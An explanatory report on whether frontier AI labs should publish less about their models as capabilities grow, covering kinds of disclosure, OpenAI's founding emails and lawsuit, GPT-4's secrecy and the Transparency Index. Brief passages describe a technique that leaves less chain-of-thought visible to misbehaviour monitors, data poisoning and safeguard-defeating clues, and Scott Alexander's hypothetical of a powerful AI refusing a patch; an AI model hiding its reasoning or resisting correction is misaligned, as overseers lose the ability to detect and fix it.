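# Whether frontier AI labs should withhold technical details of their models as capabilities grow

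## What a lab can withhold, and from whom

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For years they described their systems in papers, much as university scientists do, but they now publish far less about how they build them. In Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, a developer of open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI dates this change to OpenAI's launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, after which the field moved from research toward products. Labs withhold details partly for commercial reasons. They also argue that publishing a method could be unsafe because it could help a competitor go faster or help someone who wants to do harm. Critics reply that outsiders cannot check a danger they know nothing about, and that the safety argument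 is suspiciously convenient for companies that also profit from secrecy.

The question is whether a lab should publish less about how its models work as they become more capable. Answering yes requires a reason that gets stronger as models improve, so it differs from thinking that labs should always have kept everything private or always have hidden a little. The question also covers only part of what a lab knows. For example, a lab could hide its training recipe and still report every accident.

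### How labs make a frontier model

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives an admittedly simplified account of how a lab develops a model. The lab builds a large computer, uses it to train the model on a very large body of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out what the model can do.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Once training stops, anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it.

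Researchers measure pretraining by log-perplexity, also called the loss, which is the model's average error on text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. On OpenAI's own internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model at about 0.76 began to produce new results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability on the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47% between the first of those figures and the last. That looks like a modest gain for so large a difference in what the models can do, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have read the new abilities off the number in advance.

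Post-training covers the later stages of training. The most important of these for this report is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for passing tests. Many models now also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People and monitoring programs can check this reasoning for signs of problems.

A person who reads a complete description of a method still needs data, engineers and a computer that can supply the compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training. Anyone who obtains the weights needs only enough hardware to run the finished model, because the training has already been done.

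### Method, progress and safety

Method information describes how a lab made a model. It covers the model's architecture (the layout of its neural network), size, data, training procedure and compute. Examples include the proportions of code, books and web pages in the pretraining data and the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as commercially sensitive.

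Progress information is how capable a lab's models are, including unreleased ones, and how fast they improve. OpenAI's loss figures belong here. So does the news that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

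Safety information is what a lab knows about danger: test results, known failures, incidents and safeguards. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* points out that OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, and that outside experts might have spotted the problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

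The case for secrecy depends on the kind of information. The risk that a training recipe would speed up a rival is no reason to hide an accident. Similarly, a worry about building more capable systems doesn't automatically apply to describing existing ones. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an essay partly about language models that carry out tasks on their own, expresses hesitancy about deliberately accelerating the development of such agents but much less concern about spreading information on what they can do.

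The same technical detail can be useful to rivals and important for safety. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model also means that it and others like it will show less of their "thinking". This tells rivals about a design worth trying, but it also warns people who rely on the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. It is hard to give that warning precisely without revealing something about the design.

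Readers can also infer a lab's methods from the progress it reports. OpenAI published a graph of its models' losses without explaining how it trained them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. He concluded that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The graph also showed a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal model. His inference is not certain, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during those years, which could distort the comparison. A competitor with its own loss figures could probably make a more reliable inference.

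The table gives a first estimate of what different readers would learn from seven items. "Attacker" means anyone who wants to misuse, sabotage or steal a model.

| Item | A rival learns | An attacker learns | A safety researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (method) | Which designs to copy and which experiments to skip | Little, without weights or a large computer | Whether the model's reasoning appears as readable text |
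| Training data (method) | Which sources and mixtures pay off | What dangerous material the model may have absorbed; where to plant corrupting text | Whether test questions were in the training data |
| Training procedure (method) | How to get more from the same compute | How the lab trained in its safeguards, a clue to defeating them | Whether the rewards could have taught the model to cheat on tests |
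| Loss figures (progress) | How far ahead or behind it is in pretraining | Almost nothing | How fast general ability is rising |
| Test scores (progress, or safety if the test measures a danger) | Which abilities are within reach | Which model is most worth misusing | Whether the model is near a danger threshold |
| Incidents (safety) | Which failures to guard against | A weakness, perhaps one still open | How safeguards fail in practice |
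| Existence of an unreleased model (progress) | The lab's pace | A target for theft | That a system exists which outsiders may not have tested |

The attacker's column has the least in it for loss figures and architecture, while the rival's column is full in nearly every row. This fits the impression described in the Interconnects essay that most of the downsides of transparency concern corporate competition, at least assuming the leading labs will not post their weights online. However, the essay predates the events of 2026, and its writer is a self-described advocate of openness.

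### Weights and customers are separate decisions

A lab can decide separately whether to publish a model's technical details, release its weights, or offer it to customers. Arguments about publishing details often turn into arguments about the other two decisions.

A lab can release a model's weights without publishing how it was trained, or the reverse, so the labels "open" and "closed" don't reliably show what it has withheld. Mistral 7B, released by the French company Mistral AI in 2023, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the weights, but its paper describes the architecture and not the training data. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights), the mixture of training data and the compute, while the company kept the weights and sold access through its own servers. DeepMind described Chinchilla at length in a 2022 paper but neither released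 the weights nor sold access.

The decisions constrain each other somewhat. A lab that releases weights also reveals the architecture, because nobody can run the model without knowing it. A lab that sells access lets every customer measure what the model can do, whatever the lab publishes. A release has less effect than it seems to if few people can use it. Solaiman and colleagues, whom the Interconnects essay quotes, distinguish releasing a component from access to it, which also requires computing infrastructure and technical skill.

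*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, those sources described a debate over whether to withhold future frontier models from customers and use them only internally, and even whether to continue training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

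METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that building a powerful model and using it inside the company can already endanger the public. One of its examples is image generators without the usual restrictions, which can produce extremely realistic pictures of arbitrary scenes. A malicious user can fool people more easily if they don't know such systems exist, because they won't know to distrust the pictures. A lab could reasonably refuse to sell such a tool and still announce what it does. The public can't test a model that is only used internally, so what the lab says about it matters more.

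### Who gets to know, and when

A public document reaches rivals, attackers, officials and academics alike, so a lab that only publishes has to omit anything it would withhold from the reader it fears most. It can instead share some details with selected people. The Interconnects essay recommends structured access for the most sensitive details, such as new algorithmic tricks or weights from before safety training. Prescreened researchers would use a model in a secure setting, independently of the lab.

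Anthropic gives some outside evaluators more access than others. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they may publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier. Six of its employees work as embedded evaluators, with Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Even they cannot see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information.

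The public gets even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project that began before the embedding, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that exactly what drives the speedup is commercially sensitive and could be a roadmap for others. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the terms used above, the public received progress information, and Anthropic withheld the supporting evidence because much of it would have revealed method.

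Labs can also share information with governments, and in some places the law requires them to. Transformer gives the clearest case for treating officials separately from the public. If a company learns that its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, it should tell biosecurity experts and governments immediately, but it should not publish the details on its website.

A lab may want to share technical details even with its rivals. Labs usually guard pretraining figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, which found no comparable numbers from other companies. Pachocki published OpenAI's because he wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss, which they cannot do if each hides its loss figures. He conceded that competitors would get a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but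 thought publishing was still worthwhile.

Some technical details become safer to disclose as they age. METR's report also mentioned an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released. Competitors would have wanted to know about it then, but four years later the information is almost harmless. The oldest points on OpenAI's loss graph have presumably also lost their value to rivals, while the newest have not. Safety information is different because people need it while the model is in use. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and in the meantime, as Transformer complained, outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested the model at all.

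The event that triggers disclosure also matters. Labs usually disclose a model's capabilities at launch, in a system card that also covers its tests and safeguards. A rule tied to launches would never apply to a model that a lab keeps for itself. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to when they notice them, so that the public has longer to prepare.

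## The founders' debate about open release, 2015–2018

On 2 January 2016, almost seven years before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's founders agreed in a short email exchange that an AI lab should publish less as it gets closer to very powerful systems. Three weeks earlier, they had launched OpenAI with a public promise to share whatever it developed. A lawsuit has since made much of their correspondence public, so outsiders can follow how they came to hold both positions at once.

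### Openness as protection against a single winner

OpenAI began as a response to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His email is the earliest in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the founders' emails. Musk feared DeepMind, which Google already owned. He told Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher in those years, called most of what the founders wrote about the lab rubbish, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024).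 He accused them of abusing DeepMind's openness in letting them into its labs.

The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, with pledges of more than a billion dollars. The journalist Steven Levy reported that it would make its results public and its patents royalty-free (quoted in P2P Foundation, *Open AI*). In Levy's interview with Altman and Musk, Altman said that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone (quoted in Alexander 2015, *Should AI Be Open?*).

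The two men gave a safety reason for this. Musk thought that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. When Levy asked whether they wouldn't be empowering "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good and can together contain the ones who aren't. He argued that if everyone has AI, the AIs of the well-meaning majority can stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing can counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI if it goes wrong or Dr. Evil gets hold of it. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) recounts a dinner at which the founders concluded that many independent systems would be safer than a few controlled by big corporations, because the independent ones would check each other.

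This works only if the many AIs are roughly equal in power, so that a coalition can outweigh any one of them, and their owners can control them. It also assumes that defence isn't much harder than attack, because otherwise many well-meaning owners might not be able to undo the damage that one hostile owner does.

The founders used "open" to mean both spreading AI systems and publishing research. The argument also supports spreading systems more than publishing research, because few people could afford to repeat the training that a paper describes.

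In private, Altman and Musk had already discussed exceptions. Altman's plan of June 2015 included "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed with the whole plan. On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, Altman emailed Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman's answer to Levy did not allow for such a veto. OpenAI (2024) published the email in the post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

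The launch was also a recruiting drive. While editing the opening of the announcement with Altman, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI couldn't match its rivals' salaries. It first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year and added $100,000 the day after the launch, whereas Facebook's lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Brockman wanted the announcement to appeal to researchers. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, which he thought was the best way for it to become a leading research institution. Academic careers depend on publications, so a promise to publish had some value to the people OpenAI was trying to hire.

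### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published his essay six days after the launch. He begins with a fable about a group in 1920 who fear what the first country to build an atomic bomb will do with it. To prevent a monopoly, they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send instructions to every household. But anyone who assembles it slightly wrong blows up half the world, and within a week people in both hemispheres have made that mistake.

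Alexander's argument about AI depends on several assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", a jump from unimpressive to superhuman AI that is too sudden for anyone to adjust to. He imagines a program that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. He offers human evolution as evidence. Our ancestors took many millions of years to start making spears but only tens of thousands more to build nuclear weapons, and the brain changes responsible may have been as crude as an increase in size. Once AI researchers found a few basic principles, they might therefore be able to reach human level and pass it by simulating more neurons. In that case, there would be no period in which everyone owned a useful AI and the good ones restrained the bad, as the founders' safeguard required.

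Evolution is fairly weak evidence about the speed of an engineering project. Much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons also came from accumulated knowledge rather than better brains. Alexander's guess about size has held up better. Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, told Musk in July 2017 that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and lacked only modern hardware. But building bigger computers takes years and a great deal of money, which suggests slower progress than in Alexander's example.

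He also assumes that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, because computers follow their instructions rather than the intentions behind them. He notes that Google Maps still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff, even after Google's best engineers had refined it for years. Google could patch the program, but a system more powerful than its makers might not accept a patch, because it would be pursuing the goal it had rather than the one they meant to give it. Careful developers therefore have to test early versions at length and hope that the results still hold for much more capable ones.

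Alexander pictures the result as a race. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, so he skips the testing and would win any fair race. The hope had been that the smartest researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him an unfair advantage. If Dr. Good publishes his results as he goes, Dr. Amoral benefits from their work too, and the most careless developer in the world sets the pace.

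Alexander mentions only in passing that Dr. Amoral has a supercomputer, but the danger of publishing the plans depends heavily on whether one is needed to use them. If anyone with a laptop could use the plans, some careless person surely would. If they need a machine that only a handful of organisations own, the danger depends on how careless those organisations are.

Finally, Alexander argues that openness protects against a smaller danger than the one it creates. He points out that competitors overtook Microsoft despite its dominance in operating systems, and that the poor would get AI too because software costs almost nothing to copy. Governments can also break up or regulate a company that becomes too strong. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for officials to react, but in such a fast takeoff the founders' plan for a balance of many AIs would fail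 anyway. Alexander would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google, but he thinks extinction would be far worse.

I think this is the weakest part of the essay. Alexander writes as if concentrated power could do serious harm only in a fast takeoff, but a company could also accumulate power over several years while officials watched and failed to act.

He also treats openness as one decision. A post published by the Future of Life Institute in the debate's first year rejected both complete secrecy and complete openness, and pointed out that there is no single scale between them. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) likewise considered openness about source code, science, safety techniques and capabilities separately.

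Alexander was unsure, and hoped the founders knew something he didn't. He guessed that OpenAI might be an act of desperation by careful people who needed the help of academics and open-source programmers to get ahead. He also hoped they had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had proposed such a process to Musk four weeks earlier.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

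Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk that morning to congratulate him on landing a rocket and object to the interviews Musk and Altman were giving. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He thought there were good arguments that it was very dangerous, linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious ones, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the documents in Musk's lawsuit.

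Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders within minutes, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to join OpenAI, replied within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI.

Sutskever didn't dispute any of this. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

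Sutskever's reason for secrecy gets stronger as models improve. An early result leaves a reckless developer with years of research still to do, while a late one might leave him with little to do but run the system. Sutskever didn't say at what point OpenAI should stop sharing its methods, who would decide, or whether it should go on publishing its failures and safety tests afterward.

He also changed the purpose of openness. In the interview with Levy, it meant that many people would have their own AI and could keep a dominant company in check, whereas in the email it meant that everyone would benefit from an AI that OpenAI had built. One organisation could share those benefits generously while keeping sole control of the AI. The founders may not have noticed the difference, or they may have trusted a nonprofit with that control.

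Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence that he had thought the question through, but he agreed to something similar in March 2016. Brockman sent him draft answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*. In them, Brockman said that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk replied that this sounded good. The founders were therefore willing to state the exception publicly, though much less prominently than the original promise.

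Hassabis had a stake in the outcome, because a norm of open release would have put pressure on Google. AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of an article from The Verge, reports that some months later Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him. The staff feared OpenAI would persuade the public that any closed-source AI was wrong. This is a reason to be wary of Hassabis's motives, but it doesn't affect Alexander's argument.

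### Helping Google for free

The founders soon changed their minds about what they needed to build AI. In February 2016 Sutskever thought researchers were held back more by a lack of key ideas than by a lack of large computer clusters. By July 2017 he was telling Musk that the right algorithms would follow once researchers had enough hardware. He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000.

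The need for money led to talks about a for-profit company, which turned into a dispute over control. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk, a fellow founder, that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and that his terms gave him a path to becoming the dictator. The same fear had been behind OpenAI's launch in 2015, when the founders' public answer was to give the technology to everyone, but in 2017 they argued about shares and board seats instead.

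On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, which showed 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Late that night Karpathy wrote to him again. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at around $250 million, not counting compute, and doubted that OpenAI could raise enough to compete. If it couldn't compete and still did its research in the open, he argued, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free". He thought Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and use it at scale, while the advance alone did little for anyone without that scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman a few hours later and called it "exactly right".

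OpenAI didn't name the author when it first quoted this email, but Karpathy's name is on the copy in *OpenAI Email Archives*. He had been on OpenAI's founding team and by 2018 was working for Musk at Tesla. He mainly recommended that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow", so he was proposing a deal with his own employer.

Karpathy's reason for secrecy applies to any useful result that a bigger rival can exploit, even if the result is far from AGI. It therefore supports keeping methods private from the start more than publishing less as models improve. The founders believed that a victory for Google would be dangerous, so the reason wasn't purely commercial.

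Sutskever and Karpathy both assumed that a developer with enough hardware could quickly use published research. As that hardware became more expensive, fewer developers could do this, and the most obvious one in 2018 was Google. The unscrupulous actor in Sutskever's email and the competitor in Karpathy's could be the same company. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a lab had withheld a paper for safety or to protect its position.

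Other critics worried more about developers who were still unknown. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI's shared results made it easier to create more competitors to DeepMind, some of which might care less about safety than either lab did.

Brockman had sent Musk his own answer about an hour before Karpathy's second email. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. He thought that to keep it, OpenAI had to "be perceived as" providing a public good to researchers and as keeping other developers "honest and open" by its example. That wording suggests he may have valued openness partly for OpenAI's reputation. He also wrote that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. He was explaining why it did not measure itself by Karpathy's chart, and may only have meant that it preferred working demonstrations.

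### The Charter

OpenAI made its expectation of secrecy official in April 2018 with the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of how it would pursue AGI. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It stated that OpenAI was then publishing most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" when Altman sent him a draft a week before publication.

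This was more precise than Sutskever's email, because OpenAI now expected to publish less research on building AI and more on making it safe. The mention of security fits a worry Musk raised in July 2017, when he sent the others an article on China's AI plans and warned that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

OpenAI again set no threshold in the Charter. It also gave no competitive reason for publishing less, although Musk had endorsed one in writing two months before. It may have rejected Karpathy's argument, as it rejected the merger with Tesla. Either way, the Charter gave readers no reason to expect that OpenAI would withhold research because a rival might profit from it. Ten months later, OpenAI cited the risk of misuse when it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model.

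### How the emails came out, and what the court decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest backer (Fortune, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024). OpenAI responded on 5 March with a post that quoted several of the emails (*OpenAI and Elon Musk*, 2024). OpenAI argued that Musk had always understood that the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI, and cited Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" as proof. The quotation from Sutskever in the body of the post ends just before his remark about recruitment.

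Court filings made many more emails public in November 2024, and OpenAI published others in December, mainly to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. The 2024 copies hid the name of the person who sent Musk the link to Alexander's essay, but the documents from the 2026 trial name Hassabis. Each side had reason to release what helped it, so the public record is probably not a fair sample of what the founders told each other.

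The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California. Musk wanted OpenAI to pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles and undo its corporate restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). None of those demands would have required OpenAI to publish its research.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that he had three years to bring a claim about the charitable trust and two to bring one about unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The case ended before jurors could weigh whether the founders had broken promises to Musk, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as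 jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had ever had a duty to be open. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

### A safety plan or a recruiting tool?

OpenAI's defenders can read the emails as evidence that the founders had a safety plan from the start. A more cynical reading is that the founders used openness to recruit and dropped it once it became a disadvantage.

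The timing of these messages partly supports the view that the founders planned to limit openness for safety reasons. Altman raised exceptions to open release in June 2015 and the board's veto that November, before OpenAI had launched. Sutskever wrote his email years before the company had a product to protect. The messages are hard to explain as an excuse for protecting profits, because there were none yet. They were also private, so the founders weren't writing for the public. However, Musk was a major donor who worried about AI risk, which gave the others a reason to sound careful.

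Sutskever planned for OpenAI to become more secretive but named no capability or test that would trigger the change, so his plan is compatible with almost anything OpenAI did later. Altman described bylaws he intended to write, but that isn't evidence that the board ever used them to stop a release.

Sutskever's parenthetical remark is the strongest evidence for the cynical reading. The only reason he gave for continuing to share everything was recruitment, and Musk had described the launch announcement in similar terms a few weeks earlier.

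Later evidence also suggests that Altman saw open release as a way to hold back competitors. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email, from the trial, in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware, before the rival company Stability AI or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. But he wrote this almost seven years after OpenAI's launch, so it is only weak evidence of what he believed in 2015.

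I think both readings are partly right. The founders seem to have sincerely expected to become more secretive for safety, and to have stayed open in the meantime largely because it helped them hire. They also believed in spreading AI widely, and Altman privately called a "distributed version of the future" the safest one. But that belief was about who should have the technology, and the private emails contain little support for the idea that publishing the science would itself make anyone safer. When Hassabis challenged them on it, Sutskever conceded the point the same morning.

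OpenAI was making the safety argument before ChatGPT became a success, but the emails can't establish that safety was the reason it eventually stopped publishing its methods. Which details it withheld, and when, would be better evidence. If OpenAI was following its Charter, it should have published less as its models became dangerous while continuing to share its safety research, whereas following Karpathy's advice would have meant withholding anything that Google could use.

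## What frontier labs publish and withhold today

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, five years after its Charter predicted that it would publish less. It had published GPT-3's size, data mixture and training compute, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits all three. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also withheld the rest of the architecture, the hardware, and how it built the dataset and trained the model.

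The document was still 98 pages long. Much of it covers exam results, known weaknesses and safety testing. OpenAI also explained how it had predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. It fitted a curve to much smaller models, some of which had used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. Because b is negative, the loss falls as compute grows and levels off at c. The prediction was accurate, but OpenAI drew the graph with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so readers could see that the method worked without learning how much compute GPT-4 took.

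### Competition first, safety later

OpenAI said it left out the details because of "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. It also planned to share more details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

In interviews that week, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition above safety as a reason for withholding details of GPT-4. He told The Verge that the model had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many others wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason", but he expected that to change as models became able to do more harm. *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023) reports the same ranking. *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (Stanford eCorner, 2023) reports that Sutskever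 argued the following month that open-sourcing powerful future models would be irresponsible, while accepting that current ones were not that capable.

By its chief scientist's account, OpenAI stopped publishing its methods before safety was a strong reason to stop. That decision seems closer to Karpathy's advice about Google than to the Charter.

In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, The Verge's reporter, Vincent, also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach. Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if AGI was going to be unbelievably potent, open-sourcing it made no sense. This differs from what he wrote to Musk in 2016, when he defended sharing everything as a temporary policy that helped with recruitment. He may have come to think that even the temporary policy was a mistake. Vincent had asked about sharing research,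 but Sutskever answered about open-sourcing AI, which usually involves releasing the model itself. A good reason to keep a powerful model's weights private isn't necessarily a good reason to withhold its size.

Some observers suspected a legal motive, because AI companies were facing lawsuits over copyrighted training material. Sutskever told Vincent that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He didn't reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

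Sam Altman later sounded less sure about secrecy. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap open-weight model that shook the industry, he said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about explaining its technology, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Less than three months later, OpenAI released its o3 model and again kept the size and architecture private.

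### How the Transparency Index works

The most systematic record of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition.

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, such as whether a company has disclosed the compute it used in the final training run. In 2025, 34 of them covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour, compute and training methods. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its architecture, abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 covered what happens after release.

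The researchers asked 23 companies to each fill in a report on their flagship model, and seven did. The team compiled reports on six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, and used an AI agent to look for material it had missed. Two researchers then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 answers and settled the others by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and could object or supply more information. On average, companies revised about 19 answers, and their scores rose by almost ten points.

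A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the process. A company can also earn a point on some indicators by saying it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does.

In 2023 the average score across ten companies was 37, with Amazon lowest at 12 and Meta highest at 54. The average rose to 58 in 2024, when the best of fourteen developers scored 85. In 2025 it fell to about 41 across thirteen companies, with xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14 and IBM highest at 95. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it.

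### How much transparency really fell

The researchers changed how they measured between editions, so the rise and fall in these averages doesn't necessarily mean that companies opened up for a year and then closed again. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but companies now submitted their own reports. They could earn points for facts they had never published before, and on average they released new information on about 17 indicators. Readers benefited from these disclosures, though the Index had prompted them.

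The 2025 researchers then revised the indicators, keeping only 9 unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. Some became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in post-training.

The researchers also scored a different set of companies in 2025. The scores of the nine companies included in both 2024 and 2025 fell by only five or six points on average, compared with 17 for the Index as a whole, so most of the overall drop came from the change in companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

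Among the frontier labs, Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29. Stricter indicators may explain the two smaller drops. Facts that companies have stopped disclosing are better evidence of growing secrecy. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing hardware in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025.

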